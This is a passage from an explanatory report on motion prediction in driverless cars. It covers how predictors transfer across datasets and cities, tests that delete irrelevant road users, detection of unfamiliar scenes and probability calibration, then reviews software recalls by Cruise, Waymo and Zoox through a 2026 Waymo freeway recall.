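where $k$ is the path, out of six, that ends closest to the recorded position, and $p_k$ is the probability the predictor gave it. A path that ends 2 metres away and had a probability of 0.5 scores 2.25.

The table gives the results for MTR, the largest of the three predictors.

| Training data | Training examples | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
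|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

On Argoverse 2, the network trained on Waymo's data scored 75 per cent worse than the one trained on Argoverse 2, despite training on ten times as many examples. The other two predictors also lost accuracy on every unfamiliar dataset.

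Some of this loss may come from differences in the datasets' sensors and labelling software rather than in how people drive. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the test within nuPlan, training a smaller predictor, AutoBot, on 10,000 examples from one city at a time.

| Trained in | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
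| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

People in Singapore drive on the left, which probably explains some of the city's poor transfer results. But the network trained in Boston did worse in Pittsburgh than in Singapore, so other differences between cities must matter too.

Training on all three datasets improved MTR's score by 21 per cent on nuScenes, the smallest, and put it first on the public leaderboard. Its score improved by 4 per cent on Argoverse 2 and did not improve on Waymo's data, which made up nine tenths of the combined set. MTR had trained on scenes from every dataset it was tested on, so these results do not show how well it would perform on a dataset it had not trained on.

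The improvement on nuScenes came largely from manoeuvres that are rare there. MTR's score improved from 4.85 to 2.82 on left turns, but only from 2.58 to 2.31 on straight driving. Feng and colleagues also sorted the examples by how badly a Kalman filter predicted them. The combined data improved the score from 4.52 to 2.97 on examples of medium difficulty, but only from 4.25 to 4.20 on the hardest ones.

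### More data or more varied data

Waymo's dataset is the largest and most varied of the three, with about twice the share of turns. To separate the effects of size and variety, Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on 30,000 examples from each dataset. The network trained on Waymo's data still transferred best, so size alone does not explain the dataset's advantage.

Comparing these results with AutoBot's results on the full datasets shows what volume adds.

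| AutoBot's training data | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 Waymo examples | 4.42 | 4.04 | 3.22 |
| 1,800,000 Waymo examples | 3.73 | 3.23 | 2.47 |
| 30,000 examples from the test dataset | 3.38 | 2.90 | 3.22 |

Training on sixty times as much Waymo data improved the scores on the other two datasets by 16 and 20 per cent, but the results were still worse than those from training on 30,000 examples from the dataset being tested. A company entering a new city may therefore benefit more from a modest number of local recordings than from a very large number from elsewhere.

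Feng and colleagues also pooled the three small sets, which improved scores by 3 to 4 per cent over training on the test dataset's own examples. They credit variety for much of the benefit of combining data, but the pooled set appears to have held 90,000 examples, three times as many as each small set. Pooling 10,000 from each source would have isolated the effect of variety. *DeepUrban* (2026) reports that adding city scenes recorded from the air to nuScenes' training data improved accuracy by up to 44 per cent, but this too increased both the amount and the variety of data.

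A predictor trained on Waymo's data can transfer less well than one trained on a smaller dataset. Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, trained predictors on Argoverse 2 and tested them on Waymo's data, then did the reverse. One compact model trained on Argoverse 2 had about the same average error on both datasets, counting only its top prediction. When the model was trained on Waymo's data, which had more than twice as many examples, its error was 78 per cent higher on Argoverse 2 than on Waymo's test scenes.

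Yao and colleagues suggest that how they cut the recordings may be responsible. They gave the predictors five seconds of history, where Waymo normally gives about one. The interesting part of a Waymo scene, such as a sudden turn, may then have fallen in the history, leaving an easier future to predict. Waymo's recordings are also less noisy, so networks trained on them may not have learned to handle noisier ones. No controlled experiment has tested either explanation, but both imply that the number of hours in a dataset is a poor guide to how well a predictor trained on it will work on other data.

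Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, tried to forecast the loss of accuracy before training a predictor. They trained one network to summarise scenes from 24 datasets as short lists of numbers, and described each dataset by the mean and spread of its lists. They then compared datasets using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution stands in for another. In one dimension, for two normal distributions with the same mean, it is

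$$D(\text{test}\,\|\,\text{train}) = \ln\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}}{\sigma_{\text{test}}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{test}}^2}{2\sigma_{\text{train}}^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread. If the training data have a spread of 3 and the test data a spread of 1, the divergence is 0.65. With the two reversed, it is 2.90, because much of the test data now lies outside anything in training. The real datasets showed the same asymmetry. The divergence was 358 for a predictor going from Waymo's data to nuScenes and 36,602 for the opposite direction.

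Westny and colleagues then trained a predictor on each dataset and tested it on the other 23. The ranking of the 552 pairs by divergence had a correlation of 0.81 with their ranking by error, while a comparison based only on average speed reached 0.62. Some of the agreement probably comes from easy contrasts, such as motorways against pedestrian areas. The method also can't be applied to a new place without recordings from there, but it could help a company choose which existing data to train on.

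Pedestrians may be a harder case than the vehicles in *UniTraj*. Westny and colleagues found that pedestrian datasets were very different from nearly all the others. Outside traffic, Bourached, Griffiths and colleagues trained a network to predict body poses using only recordings of walking (*Generative Model-Enhanced Human Motion Prediction*, 2020). Its error 0.4 seconds ahead was 0.65 for walking and averaged 1.27 across 14 other actions, though some of those actions may be harder to predict even for a network trained on them.

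A predictor can also lose accuracy on new scenes from the same dataset it was trained on. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) took about 45,000 scenes from Waymo's data and withheld certain road layouts from training. The withheld layouts were mostly long, straight roads, simpler than those used in training, yet minADE rose by 10 to 26 per cent in four predictors. In another test, they withheld the 15 per cent of scenes that demanded the most care from the ego vehicle. minADE rose by 9 to 23 per cent, and the share of scenes in which a predicted path ran into another road user's recorded path rose by 21 to 45 per cent. Such collisions also rose by 8 per cent for a very simple predictor that received no information about other road users, so some of the increase comes from the crowded scenes themselves.

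### Deleting road users who do not matter

A network can make accurate predictions from cues that do not cause the motion it predicts. Suppose cars in the recordings usually slow down beside full car parks, because full car parks tend to be near busy crossings. A network could learn to predict slowing from the parked cars. Its predictions would be right near the crossings but wrong beside a full car park on a fast road.

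In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) looked for this kind of reliance in predictors of the ego vehicle's own path. They asked people to watch 20-second scenes from Waymo's dataset and mark every road user whose presence would influence a human driver in any way. Five people labelled each scene, and a road user counted as relevant if at least one of them marked it. On average, only 13 per cent of road users counted as relevant.

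Roelofs and colleagues then deleted everyone else from the scene. By the labellers' judgement, the driver would have taken the same path without them, so the correct prediction had not changed. They measured sensitivity as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\text{minADE}_i^{\text{after}} - \text{minADE}_i^{\text{before}}\right|$$

where $i$ runs over the $n$ scenes. The absolute value matters because the deletions improved the predictions in many scenes. If the error rises from 0.3 to 0.5 metres in one scene and falls from 0.5 to 0.3 in another, the average error is unchanged, but this measure gives 0.2 metres.

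Across six versions of three predictors, the error changed by 0.07 to 0.23 metres per scene, or 25 to 38 per cent of the original error. The average error of one predictor, MultiPath++, rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, so most of the effect would not have shown up in an ordinary benchmark score. In most scenes the error changed by less than 0.1 metres, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, sometimes by as much as 8. In one scene, the network began to predict right turns in the middle of a straight road, and in another it missed the right turn that the driver made.

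The networks gave more weight to relevant road users than to irrelevant ones. Deleting all the relevant ones shifted the error by 0.145 metres on average, while deleting an equal number of irrelevant ones shifted it by 0.051 metres. But there are far more irrelevant road users, and deleting all of them shifted the error by 0.131 metres.

Some of these shifts have causes other than accidental correlations. A network may do badly on a scene stripped of most of its traffic because such scenes are unusual. The labels also left out indirect influence. In a queue of five cars, labellers were to mark only the one directly ahead of the ego vehicle, although braking by the first car would eventually affect the ego vehicle too. Deleting the other four therefore removes useful information. Still, Roelofs and colleagues found other signs of accidental correlations. Sensitivity grew when they trained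 a network for so long that it began to overfit, and some predictions did not follow the road layout once the other vehicles were gone. The network had apparently used those vehicles to infer where the road was, although it also had a map.

### Whether more training reduces the reliance

Larger training sets made MultiPath++ less sensitive. This version learned to predict all road users, not just the ego vehicle.

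| Share of Waymo's training set | minADE before deletion (m) | Average shift (m) | Shift relative to minADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.222 | 0.448 | 37.0% |
| 20% | 1.039 | 0.386 | 37.2% |
| 50% | 0.947 | 0.266 | 28.0% |
| 80% | 0.901 | 0.236 | 26.2% |
| 100% | 0.900 | 0.226 | 25.1% |

Most of the gain came before the training set reached half its full size. Roelofs and colleagues also tried data augmentation, or training on altered copies of scenes, but most of the shift remained. Randomly removing some stationary road users during training reduced the shift from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and also made the network more accurate on unaltered scenes. Removing road users that people had labelled irrelevant reduced another version's shift from 0.150 to 0.138 metres.

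Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, repeated the deletion test on two newer predictors. The error shifted by 12.7 per cent for MTR and 17.0 per cent for EDA. Both shifts were smaller than in 2022, though the predictors and training sets were different.

They also estimated how much each surrounding road user contributed to a prediction, using Shapley values, which average the effect of adding that road user over every order in which the road users could be added. Suppose a network's error is 1.4 metres with no surrounding road users, 1.2 with only car A, 1.5 with only car B, and 1.2 with both. Adding A lowers the error by 0.2 if A comes first and by 0.3 if it comes after B, so A's value is −0.25. B's value is +0.05, so B makes the prediction slightly worse.

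Jost and colleagues trained one predictor, QEANet, five times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. Which road users were helpful varied among the five copies almost as much as if the road users had been picked at random. If the network had learned how road users influence one another, the results should have matched much more closely.

On nuScenes, QEANet's error was 1.32 metres with no surrounding road users, 1.20 with all of them, and 1.11 with only the helpful ones. The last figure overstates how well the method would work in a car, because Jost and colleagues picked the helpful road users after seeing what happened. They also added a component that limits how much information about surrounding road users reaches the rest of the network. This reduced the shift in the deletion test from 12.7 to 11.6 per cent for MTR and from 17.0 to 14.8 per cent for EDA, but the networks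 were no better at telling relevant road users from irrelevant ones.

Navarro and colleagues used the 2022 labels for a harsher test. They trained predictors on scenes with fewer irrelevant road users, then tested them on the most crowded scenes with all the irrelevant road users deleted. The predictors' minADE was 23 to 35 per cent higher than on ordinary scenes. It was also 6 per cent higher for the simple predictor that never received other road users as input. Deletion could not have affected that predictor, so the crowded scenes must have been somewhat harder even before the deletions.

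### People around a driverless car

People may behave differently around a car with no driver. A pedestrian who cannot catch a driver's eye may wait longer at the kerb, while one who has learned that driverless cars always stop may step out sooner. Other drivers may cut in more readily for the same reason. A predictor trained on recordings from cars with safety drivers would then give the wrong probabilities, even in a city well covered by its training data.

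Suppose 30 per cent of pedestrians at a certain kind of kerb step out in front of a human-driven car and 50 per cent in front of a driverless one. A network trained on data from human-driven cars predicts 300 crossings in 1,000 encounters with driverless cars, but 500 happen. Its minADE may not change, because that measure ignores probabilities. Its average loss is 0.78, compared with 0.69 for a network with the right probability. Developers could easily overlook this difference in a large and varied test set.

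There is little field evidence on the size of this effect, and even its direction is uncertain. None of the transfer or deletion experiments compared encounters with driverless and human-driven cars. Researchers outside Waymo cannot use its public dataset to make this comparison because it does not label which drives were autonomous.

A convincing field study would drive the same model of car in the same way through the same crossings, with and without a visible driver, and record how many people step out and how close the car is when they do. It would have to run for months, because people's habits may change as they get used to the cars. Companies with driverless fleets can retrain their predictors on their own recent recordings, which include people's reactions to driverless cars. But those reactions may change again when an update makes the cars more or less assertive.

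### Recognising an unfamiliar scene on the road

If training cannot cover every situation, the car might at least detect when its predictions are unreliable. Navarro and colleagues describe several ways to do this, including estimating the predictor's uncertainty, using an ensemble of networks, and computing gradients, which indicate how strongly training on a scene would change the network.

Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, warn that when a predictor fails, often its predicted paths still look plausible and its reported uncertainty does not rise. They monitor the predictor's errors instead, by comparing its earlier predictions with what road users went on to do.

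One simple way to monitor errors is a cumulative sum:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + e_t - c)$$

where $e_t$ is the latest prediction error and $c$ is a level somewhat above the usual error. The car raises an alarm when $W_t$ exceeds a threshold. Suppose errors are usually 0.4 metres, $c$ is 0.6 and the threshold is 2. In familiar traffic, the sum stays at zero. If errors jump to 1 metre, it grows by 0.4 at every check and passes the threshold at the sixth. With two checks a second, that takes 3 seconds, in which a car travelling at 13 metres per second covers 39 metres. A threshold of 1 would halve the delay but cause more false alarms.

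Errors also vary in ordinary driving. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that these errors often fall into a low group and a high group, so a fixed threshold could flag a difficult but familiar junction as an unfamiliar scene. Their detector estimates the current group and adjusts its threshold. The 2026 version models how errors normally move between such states and requires no prior information about errors in unfamiliar scenes. It has mathematical guarantees on detection delay and false alarms, and it shortened the delay on three driving datasets.

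Shorter delays and fewer false alarms do not measure how many dangerous scenes pass without a timely warning. These methods assume that a change lasts long enough for evidence of it to build up. They are suited to a car that has entered an unfamiliar district or a snowstorm, but are not suited to a single cyclist who swerves across the road. The error becomes measurable only once the cyclist has started to swerve, and the car may hit the cyclist before the alarm comes.

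A car that receives a warning in time can slow down, leave larger gaps, or switch to a cruder predictor that allows for a wider range of behaviour. It can also ask remote staff for help or pull over. Navarro and colleagues mention a 2020 planner designed to detect unfamiliar scenes and recover from them.

The car should respond less drastically if the detector often raises false alarms. A detector that runs ten times a second and raises a false alarm in one check out of a thousand will do so about every 100 seconds. Slowing slightly each time may be tolerable, but stopping in traffic each time would itself be dangerous.

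## Three recalls over wrong predictions: Cruise, Waymo and Zoox

Between 2023 and 2025, the driverless-taxi companies Cruise, Waymo and Zoox recalled software after wrong predictions led their cars into crashes that injured nobody. The companies described the faults in reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Such reports are a rare public record of prediction failures in driverless cars.

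A recall is usually a notice to owners to bring a vehicle in for repair. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox owned all the affected cars and had updated them before filing the recalls, so the recalls served mainly to inform the public, as Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains.

| Company | Vehicles | Recalled software dates from | Crash | All cars updated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
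| Cruise | 300 | 12 January 2023 | 23 March 2023, San Francisco | 25 March 2023 |
| Waymo | 444 | 17 March 2022 | 11 December 2023, Phoenix (two collisions) | 12 January 2024 |
| Zoox | 270 | 1 August 2024 | 8 April 2025, Las Vegas | 17 April 2025 |

### A bus and a pickup that moved in unusual ways

The Cruise car was behind an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop ahead. Once the bus was in the car's lane, its rear section hid the front, and within a few seconds the bus slowed. The software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving forward and that the rear would follow it. Wessling (2023) reports in *Cruise recalls 300 robotaxis in response to crash with bus* that the car braked too late and hit the back of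 the bus at about 10 miles per hour.

The rear section of the bus was visible, and it could not slow down for long unless the front section slowed too. Suppose the bus was moving at 8 metres per second and braked at 2 metres per second squared. It would travel 12 metres in two seconds, but a prediction of constant speed would put it 4 metres further on. Extrapolating the rear section's motion, including its braking, would have been about right. Cruise's software gave more weight to an assumption about the hidden front section than to the motion it could see, much as the software in the Tempe crash had given more weight to an assumed goal than to Elaine Herzberg's measured movement.

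Waymo's fault involved a pickup being towed backwards. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes the tow truck driving straight along a center turn lane, with the pickup sticking out at an angle into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, and both were moving only a little faster than the pickup.

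Waymo says its software predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly but does not say what the software predicted. A towed vehicle normally follows directly behind the one pulling it, but the pickup did not because the wheels on its rearmost axle pointed to one side. The software may have expected the pickup to swing back into line, which would have cleared the lane.

The second collision shows a drawback of running the same software in every car. The second Waymo car was likely to repeat the first one's mistake, whereas one human driver's misjudgement is little guide to what the next driver will do.

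### A driver who might go or stop

The Zoox crash began when a passenger car came out of a driveway towards the lane of an empty robotaxi. Shepardson of Reuters reports that the robotaxi slowed and steered right because it predicted that the car would keep going. The driver instead stopped in the shoulder lane to let the robotaxi pass. The robotaxi braked hard but still hit the car.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes such crashes to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other vehicle would enter the lane. This fault differs from the first two, in which Cruise's and Waymo's software misjudged how a vehicle was moving. The car did not need to guess the bus driver's choice, because the bus was already slowing down in front of it. At the driveway, the other driver could still go or stop, and a good prediction would have allowed for both.

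Zoox says that the fault occurred only above 40 miles per hour but does not explain why. The reason may be that a slower car can make the same wrong prediction and still have room to stop. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 23 metres to stop from 40 miles per hour and 9 metres from 25. Each second it follows the wrong prediction before braking adds another 18 metres at the higher speed and 11 at the lower.

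### How overconfidence changes a plan

A planner can compare two actions by their expected costs, which are the costs of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that swerving costs 100 if the other car stops and nothing if it keeps going, while braking always costs 5. If $q$ is the predicted chance that the other car stops, the expected costs are

$$\text{swerve: } 100q \qquad\qquad \text{brake: } 5$$

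If $q$ is 0.02, swerving has an average penalty of 2, which looks better than 5 for braking. If $q$ is 0.3, the average penalty for swerving is 30, and braking is much better. If drivers stop 30 per cent of the time but the predictor gives 2 per cent, the planner will swerve every time. Over 100 such encounters, the penalties for swerving add up to about 3,000, compared with 500 for braking.

The two actions have the same expected cost when $q$ is 0.05, so an error matters only if it moves the prediction across that value. The car brakes whether the prediction is 0.3 or 0.6, but if the prediction is 0.04 when it should be 0.06, the car wrongly doesn't brake. If the cost of a collision were 1,000 instead of 100, the break-even value would fall to 0.005, and the predictor would have to get very small probabilities right.

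Braking can also cause crashes. Shepardson reports that NHTSA opened an investigation of Zoox in 2024 after its vehicles braked unexpectedly and motorcyclists ran into them from behind. Two motorcyclists were hurt, and Zoox recalled its software over that problem too. A car that brakes for every vehicle in a driveway would avoid the 2025 crash but could cause more rear-end crashes.

### Measuring calibration

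The usual way to check a predictor's probabilities is to sort a large number of predictions into groups, or bins, with similar stated probabilities. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert f_b - \bar p_b\rvert$$

where $n$ is the number of predictions, $n_b$ the number in bin $b$, $\bar p_b$ their average stated probability and $f_b$ the share of them that came true. An ECE of zero means that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies in every bin.

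For example, a predictor might assess 1,000 cars in driveways. It gives 900 of them a 0.50 chance of stopping, and half of those stop. It gives the other 100 a 0.02 chance, and 30 of those stop. The ECE is only 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.28 = 0.028, but the planner in the example above would make the wrong choice for all 100 cars in the second group.

A real test also found a large gap between predictions and outcomes despite a low average error. Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026), in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, predicted whether highway drivers would change lanes within four seconds. Their better model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.056, but when it predicted a 0.2 to 0.4 chance of a lane change, drivers changed lanes much more often than that.

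Small probabilities are especially hard to check. An event with a true probability of 0.5 per cent will usually occur between about one and nine times in 1,000 cases. Developers would need many thousands of similar encounters to tell whether the correct prediction was 0.3 or 0.7 per cent.

For predictors with several modes, developers also have to decide which mode came true. They usually pick the one closest to the recorded path, though even that mode may be several metres off. Definitions of calibration error also differ. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) uses "expected calibration error" for a measure based on the distribution of position errors, so its values can't be compared with those above.

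Wang and colleagues note that motion prediction researchers have studied calibration far less than other aspects of uncertainty. Waymo ranked MotionLM on mean average precision, which, unlike minADE, takes account of a predictor's probabilities. But it uses only their order, so halving every probability would leave the score unchanged.

### Why training can produce wrong probabilities

Each recorded scene has only one outcome, but in principle a network can still learn the right probabilities from the usual training loss. *DD-MDN* (2026), which describes a predictor of human trajectories, uses the same negative-logarithm loss as MotionLM. This loss is a "strictly proper scoring rule", meaning that its expected value is lowest when the predicted distribution is the true one. The paper therefore argues that training calibrates the predictor without further adjustment.

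*Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) disputes this. The paper tested pedestrian predictors that output a most likely position and an ellipse of uncertainty around it, and found that they were often overconfident or underconfident when trained with the usual loss.

The theory and the test results are compatible. The theory concerns the average loss over all situations, but training minimises the average over the recorded scenes, which the network may partly memorise. Suppose the typical error in each direction is 0.3 metres on training scenes and 0.6 metres on new ones. The training loss is lowest when the network states an uncertainty of 0.3 metres. If errors follow a bell curve, the share of people within $r$ times the true spread is

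$$1 - e^{-r^2/2}$$

A circle whose radius is twice the stated spread should contain 86 per cent of people. On new scenes, the true spread is twice the stated spread, so the circle contains only 39 per cent.

Social-LSTM, one of the predictors, produced regions that should have contained 99 per cent of the recorded positions in ETH, a small pedestrian dataset, but contained about 82 per cent. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues report that networks overfitted this dataset. More recordings would probably reduce the part of the error that comes from overfitting.

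Modes can also overlap. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) notes that most networks output all their modes at once, largely independently, and often produce near-duplicates with similar scores. If three modes all show a car pulling out and each has a probability of 0.3, a planner has to recognise them as one event with a probability of 0.9. The paper proposes generating the modes one after another, so that each depends on the earlier ones.

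### Correcting the probabilities

The simplest corrections adjust the trained predictor's outputs without changing the predictor, using recordings it did not train on. Isotonic regression replaces each predicted probability with an observed frequency, without ever reversing the order of two predictions. Suppose three equally large groups of events have predicted probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the events happen in 5, 30 and 20 per cent of cases. The last two frequencies are in the wrong order, so the method merges those groups and assigns both 25 per cent.

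Kılınç and colleagues used isotonic regression to reduce their better model's ECE from 0.056 to 0.022, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 94.4 to 95.0 per cent. For a simpler model, ECE fell from 0.093 to 0.036 and accuracy fell from 89.8 to 89.4 per cent. Neither model is a neural network, but isotonic regression works on any model that outputs probabilities.

These probabilities might not hold on the road, however, because the test set appears to have contained far more lane changes than ordinary traffic does. For example, lane changes might make up half the test cases but only one in 20 cases on the road. If the evidence the model uses is otherwise the same, a stated probability of 0.5 that was correct in the test would mean an actual probability of 0.05 on the road.

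Another correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a constant called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. With two outcomes and a temperature of 2, this takes the square root of the odds. If the network gives a driver a 0.98 chance of going and 0.02 of stopping, the odds of 49 to 1 become 7 to 1, and the chance of stopping rises to 0.125, enough to make the planner in the example brake. Kılınç and colleagues cite a driving study by Ozkan and colleagues in which temperature scaling reduced ECE only from 0.043 to 0.038.

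Such corrections change every prediction with the same stated probability in the same way. If temperature scaling raises the probability of stopping from 0.02 to 0.125 for a driver hesitating in a driveway, it does the same for a driver who is already halfway into the lane and really has a 2 per cent chance of stopping. The car would then brake needlessly for the second driver. Fixing this requires a network that gives the two drivers different probabilities.

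Kılınç and colleagues also tested Venn–ABERS, a method that gives a range instead of a single probability. It fits the correction twice, once as if the event will happen and once as if it will not. A planner could brake whenever the range includes its break-even probability. But the method's guarantee assumes independent examples, and successive moments of the same drive are not independent.

Another approach changes the training itself. In *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction*, Marvi, Rist and colleagues (2025) trained a network to output an amount of evidence for each mode. The probability of a mode is its share of the total evidence. Evidence of 8 and 2 therefore gives the same probabilities as evidence of 80 and 20, namely 0.8 and 0.2, but the larger total indicates less uncertainty about them. Training penalises evidence for modes that turn out wrong.

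On the Argoverse 1 dataset, this reduced ECE from 0.04 to 0.00 (rounded to two decimal places). An ensemble of separately trained networks, which takes much longer to run, left it at 0.04. On Argoverse 2, the new method's ECE was 0.01. Its wADE, the error weighted by the stated probabilities, was slightly worse than the original network's, at 1.94 metres against 1.85 on Argoverse 1 and 2.98 against 2.91 on Argoverse 2. This is expected because wADE can reward overconfidence.

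Marvi and colleagues also used uncertainty to choose training data. They trained a network on half of Argoverse 2 and then added another quarter of the dataset. Adding randomly chosen scenes gave a wADE of 2.92 metres, while adding the scenes with the most uncertain predictions gave 2.77. Many of the uncertain scenes were complex or rare, such as one where it was unclear whether a vehicle would yield to a nearby pedestrian. A company could use uncertainty to find such scenes in its recordings without listing every kind in advance. This would probably miss cases like the Zoox crash, though, where the predictor was confident and wrong.

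### Whether better calibration prevents collisions

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues tested the effect on planning by placing a small simulated robot among recorded pedestrians. The robot's planner used the size of the predicted ellipses to decide how much room to leave. The team trained each of four predictors twice, once with the usual loss and once with a loss that rewards calibration, and tested each pair on four sets of scenes. The table gives four of the 16 comparisons, with the usual loss first in each cell. Calibration error here is the average gap between the share of people who should be inside an ellipse and the share who are.

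| Predictor and scenes | Calibration error | Average position error (m) | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSTIGCN, ETH | 0.157 → 0.060 | 1.14 → 3.25 | 20% → 9% |
| Social-STGCNN, UNIV | 0.132 → 0.056 | 0.72 → 0.66 | 29% → 15% |
| Basic LSTM, ZARA | 0.185 → 0.047 | 0.41 → 0.44 | 18% → 11% |
| Social-LSTM, HOTEL | 0.113 → 0.102 | 0.34 → 0.30 | 5% → 9% |

In the first row, the predictor's position error nearly tripled, but collisions fell by more than half. The robot also took longer routes, 20.6 metres on average instead of 15.8, so it may have avoided people partly by being more cautious. Across all 16 comparisons, the collision rate fell in ten, rose in five and stayed the same in one. Most of the increases came where calibration had improved only slightly or had worsened. Each set had between 44 and 108 runs, so a difference of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

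Calibration also depends on where the predictor is used. For DSTIGCN with the new loss, the average calibration error was 0.056 when training and test scenes came from the same places and 0.152 when they came from different ones. On one of the four unfamiliar sets, the new loss did worse than the old one. A predictor carefully calibrated in one city may therefore be overconfident in another.

### What the companies did not publish

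None of the three companies published its predictor, the probabilities the predictor gave before the crash, or the data it was trained on. Cruise and Waymo left the cause section of their recall reports blank, and Zoox repeated its description of the fault there. It isn't clear whether each wrong prediction came from a neural network or from hand-written assumptions.

The reports therefore do not show that missing data caused the crashes. A shortage of buses in Cruise's data seems unlikely, because Wessling reports that the software had recognised the bus as articulated, and such buses are common in San Francisco. The timing was unusual, because the front section disappeared from view just before the bus slowed. Recordings of a pickup travelling backwards at an angle are more likely to be scarce, but Waymo does not say whether it had any.

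Zoox's account of the driver's behaviour also varies. In its report to NHTSA, Zoox wrote that the other vehicle "incrementally encroaches" on the lane. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash*, it said that the car was "quickly approaching" the lane. A fast approach is a better reason than a slow creep to expect a driver to keep going. The car may have done both, approaching quickly and then edging forward.

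One crash cannot show that a prediction was overconfident, either. If a predictor correctly gives a driver a 2 per cent chance of stopping, drivers will still stop in about two of every 100 such encounters. Zoox says it confirmed the cause through simulation and analysis, so it may have compared many similar encounters, but it did not publish the results. NHTSA's recall summary, *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2025), mentions only "an inaccurate prediction" and does not give the predictor's confidence.

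### What a fast repair proves

Cruise updated the software in its whole fleet two days after its crash, Zoox nine days after and Waymo 32 days after, each having found a fault that it considered responsible. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called such fleet-wide updates one of the great benefits of driverless cars over human drivers and expected voluntary recalls to become "commonplace". The benefit is real, since human drivers do not all improve when one of them makes a mistake.

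However, a company can spread a new fault just as quickly. Cruise says that a release on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the bus crash, introduced the part of its software responsible for it. An update that makes a car more cautious about vehicles in driveways could also make it brake unexpectedly more often.

The companies' evidence that the repairs work comes mostly from their own tests. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise states that the bus scenario "would not recur" after the update. Simulation can support this claim for the original crash and the variations engineers think of, but it is weaker evidence about related cases that nobody simulated, such as a lorry whose trailer hides the cab.

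A short period without another crash is weak evidence that a software update worked. Cruise's cars had driven just over a million miles without a driver before the bus crash. If the fault caused one crash per million miles on average and the update did nothing, the chance of no repeat in the next million miles would be 37 per cent. Cruise would have needed about 3 million miles without a repeat to rule out the old rate with 95 per cent confidence. For an event as rare as Waymo's towed pickup, the distance would be far longer.

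Before updating the software, Zoox stopped all its driverless cars. Two days later it let them drive again, but only on routes with speeds below 40 miles per hour, and it lifted that limit after the update. The limit reduced the risk without relying on the predictor, provided Zoox was right that the fault occurred only at higher speeds.

In December 2025, Waymo announced another recall because its cars had illegally passed school buses. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed that its recent software fixes were sufficient and refused a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts.

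A more informative test for a fault like Zoox's would run the old and new software on thousands of recorded driveway encounters that engineers had not used to develop the repair. Zoox could then publish how often drivers stopped at each predicted probability and how often each version would have braked unnecessarily.

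## Waymo's 2026 recall over road closures and police directing traffic

The recalls of 2023 to 2025 followed mistakes about how a vehicle would move. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars over two faults of a different kind. Its cars had driven into closed freeway lanes, and one had driven off while a police officer was holding traffic at an intersection. In such scenes, a car has to interpret a row of cones, a patrol car or a raised hand, as well as predict where everyone will be in a few seconds. California had already banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways by the time of the recall.

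### From the May closures to the November recalls

Waymo began offering freeway rides in late 2025. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May 2026. Waymo stopped freeway driving and recalled 3,871 cars. The software update began on 16 June, according to the recall summary, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). The cars returned to freeways over the summer, and by October they were entering closed lanes again.

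| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 6 November | Waymo counts eight incidents in closed freeway lanes |
| 5 November | Three Waymos enter a construction closure on US Highway 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A Waymo tries to pass a police road block on Interstate 280 in San Francisco; Waymo restricts its freeway driving |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) bans driverless Waymos from the state's freeways |
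| 17 November | The ban becomes public, and Waymo says it has paused freeway driving in its other markets too |
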